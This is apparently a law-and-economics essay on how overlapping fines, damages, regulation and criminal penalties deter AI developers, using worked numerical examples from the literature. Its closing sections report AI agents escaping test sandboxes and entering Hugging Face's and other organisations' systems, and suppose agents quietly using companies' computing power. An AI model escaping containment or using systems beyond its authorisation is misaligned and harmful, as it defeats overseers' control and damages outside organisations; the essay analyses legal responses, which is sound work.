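Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, uses the example of toxic waste leaks to argue that the penalty could in theory rise to infinity without deterring too much, as long as firms that meet the standard are sure of paying nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $700 precaution would prevent a $1,000 harm, and the authorities catch one offender in four. The multiplier rule gives a fine of $4,000, but any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution worth buying, and a much larger fine would do no damage.

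This is reassuring for AI developers, since many of the new penalties apply only to companies that break a rule. It also shows that heavy penalties for carelessness can be added to strict liability while careful developers still face the right incentives. If victims always recover their $100m and careless developers owe a further $200m, careless developers pay three times the harm in total. A launch with strong safeguards then costs the developer $6m, the same as its cost to society, while one with basic safeguards costs $17m.

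But the result holds only if the regimes apply the same standard of care. If a developer can satisfy California's attorney general and still fall short of what an Iowa jury expects, the jury's award becomes part of the cost of a careful launch.

### When developers cannot tell what counts as careful

Developers often learn what counted as reasonable care only after a court rules. Suppose courts and regulators wrongly find careful developers at fault 20% of the time. A launch with strong safeguards then costs, on average, $4m plus 2% × 20% of the total sanction, so each extra $100m of sanction adds $0.4m. The launch costs $4.8m if the total sanction is $200m, $6m if it is $500m, and $8m if it is $1bn.

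Up to $500m, these mistakes do some good because they partly offset the negligence rule's tendency to allow too many launches. Beyond that, developers start to drop worthwhile launches.

Mistakes also affect the level of care, as Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out. Two effects pull in opposite directions. Careless developers sometimes get away with it, which weakens their reason to spend money on safety. But extra spending also makes a finding of fault less likely, so it helps protect the developer from the entire bill, and this can push spending too high. Let q be the chance that a court finds the developer at fault after a harm, and let |q′| be how much that chance falls with each extra dollar of precaution. In the notation used so far, the total sanction that produces the best level of care is

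H ÷ (q + pH|q′|)

with p, q and |q′| all measured at that level of care. If extra care has no effect on q, the formula reduces to H/q, which is the multiplier rule. The more a dollar of care improves the developer's chances in court, the smaller the right sanction, and it can even be less than the harm.

Courts' errors do not cancel out just because courts are as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which errors are spread evenly around the ideal standard, yet developers would probably take too much care. The incentive to take too much care disappears if courts charge a careless party only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, because one that narrowly misses the standard then owes very little.

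In Craswell's toxic waste example, a firm has a 1% chance of a leak that would do $6m of damage, and it could change its operations so that the leak would do only $5m. The change is worth $10,000 to society (1% of $1m). If the firm does nothing and there is a leak, it has a 25% chance of being punished. The amount the firm saves in expected penalties by making the change depends on how far the change lowers that chance. So does the penalty multiplier needed to make the saving equal $10,000.

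| Chance of punishment after the change | Firm's saving with no multiplier | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

A second regime that copies the first doubles the expected penalty. That would be ideal in the second row of the table, but in the third row a change worth $10,000 to society would save the firm $20,000 in expected penalties. Whether stacking leads to too much care therefore depends on how well courts and regulators tell careful firms from careless ones, which nobody has measured for AI developers. The table also covers only how much care firms take, not how many plants they run. In the third row, a firm that makes the change expects to pay $5,000 for a risk that costs society $50,000, so there will be too many such plants.

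Craswell shows that courts could, in theory, set every penalty correctly by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant. In the third row, the firm that made the change would pay ten times the damage, or $50m, and the firm that did nothing would pay four times, or $24m. A judge would probably struggle to justify making the careful firm pay about twice as much.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that legal uncertainty usually changes a firm's precautions only slightly, but directly reduces its profits by making it more likely to fall foul of a regulator. They say this helps explain why large companies will accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. In a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add that uncertainty hurts firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that worse violations are more likely to attract it.

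If sanctions are completely unpredictable, a developer can't reduce them by adding safeguards, so they work like a tax on launching anything. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, warns that companies may respond by withdrawing from markets or keeping risky new products off them. He compared four American states that did not allow punitive damages with the rest of the country and found no sign that the damages made companies safer. Between 1988 and 1992, the four states had about 10 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with 13 to 14 in the others.

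Viscusi concluded that courts should stop awarding punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases. The evidence is fairly thin for such a large step. Four states is a small sample, and a national company might choose safety measures for its Michigan plants based on what juries in Texas could award. Exxon also paid for part of the research while it was fighting a $5bn punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Still, his doubts about deterrence matter for any claim about stacking, because a sanction deters companies only if they believe their own conduct affects it.

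### When one case triggers another

Enforcers often learn about misconduct from each other, and a company's admission to one can become evidence for the rest. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are already using its admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

The formula for T still works, since expected values add up whether or not the events are connected. But each p has to include cases prompted by someone else's case, so an agency that counts only the cases it detects itself will underestimate p.

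Suppose victims win half the time and receive $200m when they do, so the developer expects to pay them $100m. A regulator would catch the developer only 20% of the time on its own, so it sets its fine at $500m, expecting this to add another $100m. But when victims win, their evidence becomes public, and the regulator then succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall chance is therefore 50% (half of 80% plus half of 20%), and the fine adds $250m. T is $350m instead of $200m, and a launch with strong safeguards costs the developer $11m instead of $6m.

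Correlation between cases also matters if the authorities agree that only one of them will collect. Suppose two regimes each catch the developer half the time. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, and the right single payment for a $100m harm is about $133m. If they always succeed or fail together, the developer pays only half the time, and the payment has to be $200m. Correlation also brings the penalties closer together in time, so the developer is more likely to be unable to pay them all.

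### Making liability less likely instead of cutting penalties

Bierschbach and Stein (2005), in *Overenforcement*, use the term for cases where the total sanction a violator suffers, "both legal and extralegal", is more than the best amount for deterrence. The extralegal part includes losses such as R. They argue that practical constraints, and the message a change would send, sometimes rule out reducing the penalty or relaxing the standard. No court can order customers to come back, for example, and a legislature that halved the fine for lying about safety tests would seem to be excusing the lies. In those cases, Bierschbach and Stein suggest changing the rules of procedure and evidence to make liability less likely.

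Suppose a $100m harm always leads to a $100m fine, and each finding of liability also costs the developer $60m in lost business. The expected total penalty, T, is then $160m. A stricter rule of evidence that cut the authorities' success rate to 62.5% would reduce T to $100m without changing the official fine. This works because the developer loses the business only if it is found liable. If customers leave as soon as somebody files a case, a stricter standard of proof would not prevent that loss, and the law would have to screen out weak cases before they are filed.

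Requiring stronger evidence protects innocent developers from penalties, but it also lets some guilty ones escape them. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) analyzes how much evidence courts should require by weighing the benefit of deterring harm against the harm of discouraging useful activity. He finds that the best requirement has little to do with familiar tests such as "more likely than not".

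A stricter standard of proof can still work better than a smaller penalty. Suppose sanctions total $1bn, and courts find fault with 20% of careful developers and 90% of those with only basic safeguards. A careful launch then costs $8m. Halving the sanctions lowers that to $6m, but it also lowers the cost of a launch with basic safeguards to $24.5m. A stricter standard of proof that cut the two rates to 10% and 80% would also lower the cost of a careful launch to $6m, but a launch with basic safeguards would still cost $42m.

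That advantage exists only if the stricter rule spares careful developers more than careless ones, which it might not do in AI cases. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as logs and test results, and California already accuses OpenAI of withholding some. A company gains more by withholding evidence when the law requires more proof.

American lawmakers already adjust procedure in selected fields. *Heightened Procedure* (Erickson 2016) lists stricter requirements for the initial complaint, pauses on discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over documents) and review by an agency. Lawmakers adopted these mostly to stop meritless suits, not to reduce excessive total penalties, which can arise even when all the overlapping cases are well founded.

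Others object to using evidence rules in this way at all. *The Perils of Evidentiary Manipulation*, a response to a later article by Bierschbach and Stein, likens the practice to a "Faustian bargain" that threatens the legitimacy of criminal and evidence law. The concern is reasonable, because a legislature that reduces a fine has to defend the decision in public, whereas few voters would notice a change in what a plaintiff must prove. The practice would also be hard to coordinate, because each American state largely controls its own courts' procedure. California could make its cases against AI developers much harder to win and barely change T if ten other states carried on as before.

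## Why use more than one regime at all?

Legislatures could avoid the problems of overlap by keeping one regime and dropping the rest. The law comes close to this for many everyday accidents. Someone who fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage can expect a lawsuit but probably did not need an inspector's approval before starting.

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between tort liability and safety regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He gives examples in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

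Liability leaves each party to decide how careful to be, so it works best when that party understands the risk better than an agency. No agency knows, for example, the chance that a particular tree will hit a particular garage. Regulation works better when the danger is obvious to everyone, such as speeding past a school, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that most firms lack. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008) add in *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* that a government can afford research that individual firms cannot. That matters less for the largest AI developers, which can afford research and know far more about their own models than any agency does.

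Liability deters too little when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or expects nobody to sue, and either problem can favour regulation. Shavell's examples are nuclear accidents, which can cause more harm than a company could pay for, and lung cancer, whose victims may not be able to prove what caused it. AI harms can raise either problem. None of the plaintiffs suing over OpenAI's escaped agents is seeking compensation for the organisations the agents entered.

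Shavell thinks liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when somebody gets hurt, while inspectors have to check careful firms too. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, given how much lawyers cost in each case that reaches court.

AI developers know more than regulators about the risks of their systems, which favours liability. But the harm could be large and hard to trace, which favours regulation. That is a reason to consider using both.

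### A developer that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) counts liability insurance along with assets toward the total that victims could collect.

Suppose the developer in the running example, whose model could cause $100m of harm, has only $45m, including insurance, after paying for its safeguards. Even if victims always sue and always win under strict liability, the developer loses only $45m. Its expected cost is $4.25m with basic safeguards and $4.9m with strong ones, so it chooses basic.

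Now a regulator fines developers that lack strong safeguards. Any expected penalty above $0.65m closes the gap. If the regulator inspects one developer in ten, a $7m fine is enough, because the expected penalty is $0.7m.

| Safeguards | Cost of precaution | Expected damages | Total without the fine | Total with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4.5m | $4.5m | $5.2m |
| Basic | $2m | $2.25m | **$4.25m** | $4.95m |
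| Strong | $4m | $0.9m | $4.9m | **$4.9m** |
| Extreme | $9m | $0.45m | $9.45m | $9.45m |

(The last column slightly overstates the effect, because a developer that has already lost everything to its victims cannot also pay a fine. Allowing for that, the fine adds about $0.67m to the cost of basic safeguards, which is still just enough.)

The fine can be this small because damages provide most of the deterrence. If victims could not sue, a developer would save $4m by installing nothing, and the fine would have to exceed $40m.

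A fine for the act itself also deters people who could never pay for the harm. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a gain of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of damages deters only people with assets of at least 500, because anyone with less expects to pay under 50 in damages. A fine of 100 imposed every time someone commits the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

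This works only if the regulator knows which safeguards are best and can recognise them. An inspector who could not tell strong safeguards from basic ones would add $0.7m to the cost of both, and the developer would stay with the basic ones. The fine also does not correct the activity level, because a developer with strong safeguards never pays it. A release then costs the developer $4.9m and society $6m, so releases worth between those amounts still go ahead when they should not.

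### A regulatory minimum below the ideal

The developer above faced a rule that required exactly the right safeguards. In practice, companies pose different risks, and a regulator may have to apply one rule to all of them. Shavell models this case. Each firm knows the harm h that it would cause in an accident, while the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry. Every firm has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, so a firm facing liability alone chooses its precaution x to minimise

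x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the firm's assets. Firms take too little care if q is below 1 or y is below h, but the more dangerous ones still take more care, up to the point where h reaches y.

If the regulator works alone, its best rule requires the level of care that would suit a firm posing the average risk. That is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

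With both regulation and liability in place, every firm must meet the rule and pays for any harm it causes. The more dangerous firms go beyond the rule because they have more to lose from a lawsuit. The regulator can therefore relax the rule, which spares the safer firms some wasteful spending, and rely on liability to keep most of the others careful.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm that firms would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. The best rule without liability requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

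| Firms' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best rule alongside liability | Firms that the rule affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, combining regulation and liability works better than using either alone. In the last row, liability is so weak that no firm does more than the rule requires, so regulation alone does just as well. If victims always sued and every firm could pay in full, it would be best to have no rule and rely on liability alone.

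Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator understands a danger better than firms do. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best rule stays at $70 if the danger is what firms expect. It rises to $81 if the danger is greater, and no rule is needed if the danger is smaller, because firms are then already careful enough. He assumes that the regulator cannot tell firms what it knows. That may be true of technical information that firms would struggle to interpret, but it is less plausible for AI developers.

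The model assumes that courts always measure harm correctly. It also assumes that regulators know the spread of risks across the industry, though not each firm's risk, and exactly how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so the argument supports a modest regulatory minimum alongside liability but doesn't show where to set it.

### Rich and poor developers

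Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. In Shavell's model, courts award damages equal to the harm even though some injurers escape liability, when they could apply the multiplier rule and award the harm divided by the probability of liability (h/q).

Schmitz shows that if courts set damages at h/q, the harm divided by the probability that the firm is held liable, and all firms have the same assets, then combining liability with regulation is never better than using the more effective one alone. Firms that can afford to pay h/q already take the right amount of care, so a rule can only make some of them take too much. If firms are too poor for liability to work well, a rule strict enough to help requires more care than liability would induce from any of them, so liability adds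 nothing.

When firms differ in wealth and enough of them are poor, it is best to use both liability and regulation, because rich firms respond to liability but poor ones need a rule. The rule should again be laxer than it would be without liability, because it also binds rich firms that would have done better without it.

How much Schmitz's objection matters depends on whether courts use the multiplier. Van den Bergh and Visscher point out that many countries do not accept punitive damages. American courts do, but they consider many things besides the chance that an injurer escapes liability. Shavell's assumption that courts make mistakes is therefore fairly realistic.

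Schmitz also concedes that his argument for using both liability and regulation fails if the rule can vary with wealth, since the regulator could then bind only the poor firms. California did nearly the opposite in SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on the developers with the most revenue. But Schmitz assumes that rich and poor firms could cause equally large harms, and legislators may reasonably think that the richest developers build the most dangerous models. Some possible harms might also exceed what even those developers could pay.

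### When firms cannot predict the court's standard

Even a company that can pay in full may take too little care if it cannot predict what a court will require. Calfee and Craswell found that such uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) builds on this finding. It proves that if the firm's guesses centre on the right standard, great uncertainty leads to too little care and slight uncertainty leads to too much. The paper's example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was then new, and AI would be a good example now.

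In this model, once a regulatory minimum exists, firms know that no court will accept less, so they think each stricter standard is more likely than before.

Suppose a developer with plenty of money faces a negligence rule for the $100m harm. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would require no safeguards, and a 20% chance each that it would require basic, strong or extreme ones. The developer's expected cost is $4m with basic safeguards and $4.4m with strong ones, so it chooses basic. Then a regulator makes basic safeguards compulsory. The developer now rules out a court requiring none, and thinks the other three standards are equally likely. Its expected cost becomes about $5.3m with basic safeguards and about $4.7m with strong ones, so it switches to strong, although the regulator required only what the developer was already doing.

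A minimum standard of care always increases care in this model, so it makes things worse if firms were already too careful. When it helps, the best minimum is below the ideal level of care, as in Shavell's model.

The result depends heavily on how firms revise their expectations, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. A developer might instead take the minimum as a hint that courts will be satisfied with basic safeguards. That inference would have some basis, since American courts accept compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care. The developer would then have less reason to exceed the minimum, and the rule might even reduce care.

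Kolstad and colleagues also assume a regulator that never makes mistakes in choosing or enforcing the rule. Schmitz asks why courts would then be needed, since such a regulator could require the ideal level of care directly. The model is more useful if the regulator knows enough to identify clearly inadequate care but not enough to identify the ideal.

### Lenient regulators and demanding judges

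American courts generally treat breaking a safety regulation as negligence in itself, but obeying one does not prove that a firm was careful. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) explains why treating regulation as a minimum can be sensible even if regulators could demand more.

The argument depends on how an injurer's costs under negligence vary with its level of care. An injurer that falls slightly short of the court's standard pays nearly the full cost of care and still owes damages. One that ignores the standard also owes damages but saves the cost of care. If the injurer has few assets, a large violation can therefore be worthwhile when a small one is not.

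In this version of the running example, the developer has $35m in assets and courts correctly require strong safeguards. The developer also has a fifth option, middling safeguards, which cost $3m and leave a 3.2% chance of harm.

| Safeguards | Cost of precaution | Expected damages | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.5m | $3.5m |
| Basic | $2m | $1.75m | $3.75m |
| Middling | $3m | $1.12m | $4.12m |
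| Strong | $4m | $0 | $4m |

The developer's costs have two local minima, at no safeguards and at strong safeguards, each cheaper than the levels next to it. Having no safeguards is the cheaper of the two, so the developer chooses that, and society bears a total cost of $10m instead of $6m.

A regulator that requires middling safeguards removes the cheaper options. The developer then faces a cost of $4.12m with middling safeguards and $4m with strong ones, so it installs strong safeguards, which is more than the regulator required. The rule does not have to be exact, because any requirement between middling and strong would have the same effect. A rule requiring only basic safeguards would fail because the developer would install those and nothing more.

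Enforcement can also be lenient. An expected fine slightly above $0.5m is enough to make the developer choose the required strong safeguards, which cost $3m, because damages supply the rest of the incentive.

This argument requires much less knowledge from regulators than Shavell's or Kolstad and colleagues' arguments, but judges have to set the standard of care at exactly the right level and apply it without mistakes. Otherwise, liability no longer drops suddenly when safeguards are strong.

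A modest rule also works less well under strict liability, where a careful developer still pays for harm. In the example, moving from middling to strong safeguards would cost $1m and save only $0.42m in damages, so the developer would stop at middling. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that under strict liability a modest rule leads to the ideal level of care only if care also reduces the harm to an amount that a careful injurer could pay.

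Some precautions prevent accidents, as radar does on a ship, and others limit the harm, as lifeboats do. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci find that when the two kinds of precaution are separate and the injurer is not too poor, the regulator need only require the lifeboats. For an AI developer, the equivalent of lifeboats might be a system that shuts down a runaway agent before it has done much damage.

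The argument for combining a regulatory floor with tort liability fails altogether if a small violation spreads slight harm over so many people that nobody sues. Small violations then become attractive, and the floor does not prevent them. AI agents that quietly use a little of many companies' computing power might be an example. Developers also differ in wealth and risk, so no single floor will move all of them to the right level of care.

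A related problem is that damages cannot fully compensate victims for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) shows that, in such cases, a regulatory minimum can allow courts to use a higher, more efficient negligence standard. The minimum should again be below the courts' standard.

### When should approval protect a developer from lawsuits?

In the models so far, regulation adds to liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, instead use regulation to reduce liability, so that fear of lawsuits does not stop firms from doing useful things. Their two key assumptions are that courts make mistakes and that firms keep only part of the benefit they create for society. They show that without the second assumption, strict liability with damages equal to the harm would lead to the right decisions,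 and regulation would be unnecessary.

An invented example illustrates the argument. Some models have safe designs, with a 2% chance of causing $100m of harm whatever their developers do. Others have dangerous designs, with a 10% chance of causing the same harm unless their developers spend $4m on safeguards, which cut the chance to 2%. Each release is worth $8m to society, but developers keep between $0.1m and $8m of that. The government cannot subsidise developers. Courts can see whether a developer installed safeguards, but they misjudge whether a design is safe or dangerous a quarter of the time.

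To persuade developers of dangerous designs to install safeguards, courts have to award about $53m when they find that a developer needed safeguards and had none. The developer of a safe design then expects to pay about $0.27m because courts make mistakes. Some developers would earn less than that from a release, so they drop releases that would have left society $6m better off.

Now a regulator examines designs before release, and courts cut damages to $20m if the regulator has cleared the design. For the developer of a safe design, the expected cost of mistakes falls to $0.1m, so all the safe designs go ahead.

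The regulator also clears some dangerous designs by mistake. Their developers will not install safeguards, because they expect to pay only $1.5m without them. Developers who would earn less than $1.5m drop the release, which is good because releasing a dangerous design without safeguards causes society a net loss of $2m. Damages of $20m are therefore better than full immunity.

If each release were worth $12m to society, even a dangerous design without safeguards would leave society $2m better off. Discouraging it would be a mistake, and cleared developers should have full immunity. The $53m award would remain for everyone else.

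Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that, as a general rule, full immunity makes sense only for activities so valuable that society would want even careless firms to carry them out. They suggest that some vaccines and treatments for dying patients might qualify, while aircraft maintenance would not, and conclude that immunity "should be quite rare". Their argument is about efficiency, not the legal question of when federal law displaces state tort claims.

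Even for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people find useful, the case for reducing liability requires that fear of mistaken judgments would stop some safe products from being released. A company that earns billions from a model is unlikely to withhold it for this reason. The argument is stronger for small developers, or for those who give their models away and keep almost none of the benefit.

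It also requires a regulator with expertise. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that replacing courts with a regulator that makes the same mistakes brings no improvement. Under SB 53, no California official examines a model and clears it before release, so courts do not yet have a clearance on which to base a reduction.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer set aside judgment-proof firms and the motives of the people who enforce the law, and both omissions matter for immunity. Van den Bergh and Visscher warn that interest groups can sway regulators. If an industry persuades a regulator to set a weak minimum standard, victims can still sue, and that threat keeps solvent firms fairly careful. But if clearance brings immunity and the industry persuades the regulator to clear dangerous products, lawsuits can no longer correct the mistake.

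## What does criminal punishment add to fines and damages?

A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction mostly costs it money, as damages and civil penalties do. Yet in most legal systems a regulator and a criminal court can each punish a firm for the same breach. *Punish Once or Punish Twice* (Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar, 2000) concludes that it usually does not make sense to have both.

### Why a regulator's fine usually deters more

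In their model, someone gains b by breaking a rule. A regulator catches the offender with probability p and imposes a penalty of f. A criminal court convicts with probability q and imposes a fine of s. The offender goes ahead if

b ≥ p·f + q·s

The model assumes that p is larger than q. Regulatory proceedings are quicker and cheaper than a trial and require less proof, and the regulator usually does not have to show what the offender knew or intended.

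The regulator's fine f and the court's fine s both come out of the offender's wealth, so together they cannot exceed it. The model also assumes that collecting a fine costs nothing but catching offenders is expensive, so it is cheapest to catch fewer people and fine them everything they have. A dollar paid to the court cannot go to the regulator, and it deters less because the court is less likely to collect it. The best policy therefore sets f equal to the offender's whole wealth and s to zero.

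Suppose a start-up has $50m, a regulator would succeed against it 40% of the time, and a prosecutor would succeed 5% of the time.

| Regulator's penalty | Criminal fine | Expected cost to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | None | $20m |
| $25m | $25m | $11.25m |
| None | $50m | $2.5m |

Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar conclude that a regulatory penalty should normally rule out a later conviction for the same breach. American law does not have this rule. Their conclusion applies to crimes that consist of breaking a regulation, and they would keep general offences such as manslaughter.

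The result holds only if civil fines can take everything a company has. Legal maximums are often far lower. SB 53, for example, caps civil penalties at $1m per violation, and a company fined that much could easily pay a criminal fine as well, so a criminal fine would add some deterrence. But a legislature willing to create one could get more deterrence per dollar by raising the civil maximum instead, because a regulator is more likely to win than a prosecutor.

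### When criminal penalties are worth adding

Fines stop deterring offenders who have too little money to lose. Only a criminal court can impose prison, so Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar would have the regulator take all the offender's money and the court add a prison sentence if that isn't enough to deter the offence. The same problem could arise with AI start-ups, or with the largest developers after a big enough disaster. A company can't be imprisoned, so the sentence would have to fall on someone who works for it, which raises separate questions about how companies and their staff share penalties.

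The risk of punishing innocent firms can also be a reason to use the criminal courts. If regulators punish many innocent firms, obeying the rules does less to protect a firm from punishment. Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between a guilty firm's chance of punishment and an innocent firm's. Suppose a regulator sanctions 60% of guilty firms and 30% of innocent ones, while a court convicts 40% and 2%. The gap is 30 points for the regulator and 38 for the court, so a $50m fine deters more if the court imposes it.

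This seems quite likely for AI, where nobody has settled which safeguards are adequate. But it supports replacing the regulator's fine, not adding a second one. In the model, using both makes sense only if punishing the innocent does harm of its own, such as ruining a good reputation. Even then, Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar doubt that this harm would often justify both, since a wrongful conviction is more shameful than a wrongful civil penalty.

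Their next exception is collusion. If a regulator's officials gain nothing from a $50m penalty, they might accept a $25m bribe from the start-up instead, which cuts its expected cost from $20m to $10m. A bribe to the regulator does not stop a prosecutor, and a prosecution may expose the bribe. A developer facing a dozen attorneys general would struggle to bribe them all. More plausibly, a regulator might go easy on a company because the state wants its jobs or depends on it for technical information. A second, independent enforcer would help with that, but another state's civil regulator could fill that role as well as a prosecutor.

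The last exception is a regulator that enforces too little. Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar treat the regulator as a business that earns a reward for each offender it catches. It would never deter everybody, because it would then have no income. Cutting its penalties can make it work harder, since more people offend, and a criminal sanction can then make up for the lost deterrence. State attorneys general do not work like this. They may well enforce too little against AI developers, but for other reasons, such as having few staff who can read a model's logs, and prosecutors would have the same problem.

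### Punishing people instead of companies

A company acts through its staff, so the law can punish either. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) shows that under certain conditions it makes no difference which one is punished. In its model, a firm decides how much to produce and a manager decides how carefully to handle the risk.

Suppose a manager at an AI developer can skip a tedious check before a release. Skipping it saves the manager effort worth $20,000 and adds $3m to the expected harm. If the company has to pay for the harm and can see whether the manager did the check, it will make more than $20,000 of the manager's pay depend on doing it, so the company's liability gives the manager a reason to do the check.

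Fining only the manager, if the manager can pay, also gives the company a reason to take fewer risks, because the manager will demand a higher salary to work at a company that takes bigger ones. Charging either the company or the manager for the full harm produces the right amount of care, and charging both for the full harm produces too much.

Pay cannot always do this job. Segerson and Tietenberg work out who should face the penalty in each case:

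| Can pay depend on how careful the manager is? | Can the manager demand more pay when the firm takes more risk? | Who should face the full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either, but not both |
| No | Yes | The manager |
| Yes | No | The firm |
| No | No | Both |

In the bottom row, two full penalties for one harm are not excessive, because each changes a decision that the other cannot. The table also assumes that staff are indifferent to risk. If they are more averse to it than the company is, that is a reason to prefer fining the company.

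Pay at frontier developers probably adjusts closely to the company's risks, because leading researchers are scarce and can move to a rival. It adjusts less closely to the care individuals take, because thousands of people may contribute to a model, and a failure may appear after those responsible have left or be impossible to trace to anyone. Personal penalties therefore seem to make most sense for the few people who make identifiable decisions, such as approving a hacking test with the usual safeguards turned off.

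Few individuals could pay for a large harm, so prison can add to the deterrence from fines and damages. Segerson and Tietenberg first consider a rule that sends people to prison whenever harm occurs, for longer if the harm is greater. Under this rule, people generally take too little care, because society bears the harm, the prisoner's lost years and the cost of the prison, while the prisoner bears only the lost years. No prison sentence, however long, can close that gap unless the prisoner also suffers greatly from disgrace.

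A rule that imprisons people only if their care fell below a set standard works better. The threat has to outweigh what the person gains from carelessness, whatever the size of the harm. Suppose a manager earns a $100,000 bonus by skipping a test, skipping it creates a 5% chance of harm, and half of such harms lead to a conviction. The punishment then has to be as bad for the manager as losing $100,000 ÷ (5% × 50%), or $4m. If the manager has $1m, a fine can cover a quarter of that, and prison and disgrace have to make up the rest. If everyone knows the standard and the threat leads them to meet it, nobody goes to prison.

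Disgrace can replace some prison time. Lando, in *On the sanctioning of economic crime in Denmark*, points out that business people tend to have more reputation to lose than violent offenders, so short sentences with better detection may be enough. Prison also has an advantage that the wage models leave out, because a company can quietly reimburse an executive's fine but cannot serve the executive's prison sentence.

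### Who intended the hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An American company is generally guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a person, so prosecutors need a human whose state of mind they can attribute to the company.

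Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why the substitution matters. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no person at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

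Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, are more open to the idea in *AI Gone Rogue*. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could count as reckless under a part of the Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him.

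The argument has a gap because the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was testing its agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them in. The sandbox failed to contain them, which may show carelessness but is hard to describe as a plan to break into Hugging Face. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking with AI, but it cannot change what they have to prove.

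Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents escaped can say it did not know they could. After several incidents, he thinks, the next company is acting at least knowingly. Anthropic disclosed in the same summer that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, because a mistake had left some test environments connected to the internet. After these incidents, every large developer has notice of the danger.

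Notice matters a lot in some areas of criminal law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in their apartment hallway. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other animals about 30 times before, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. The jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. California's Supreme Court later held that this kind of murder requires only that the defendant knew she was endangering someone's life. An AI developer that kept running tests after dozens of escapes, without improving containment, would be in a position rather like Knoller's if somebody died.

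Kajunju's argument is weaker for hacking. The CFAA requires intent, and knowing that agents might escape is different from intending them to enter a particular computer. His argument supports a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge. It would be much stronger if employees watched an attack and let it continue, or deliberately avoided the logs, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

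Juries can also be reluctant to convict a company even when it knew of a danger. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the flaw and put savings ahead of safety, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video, and found no basis for charging the company.

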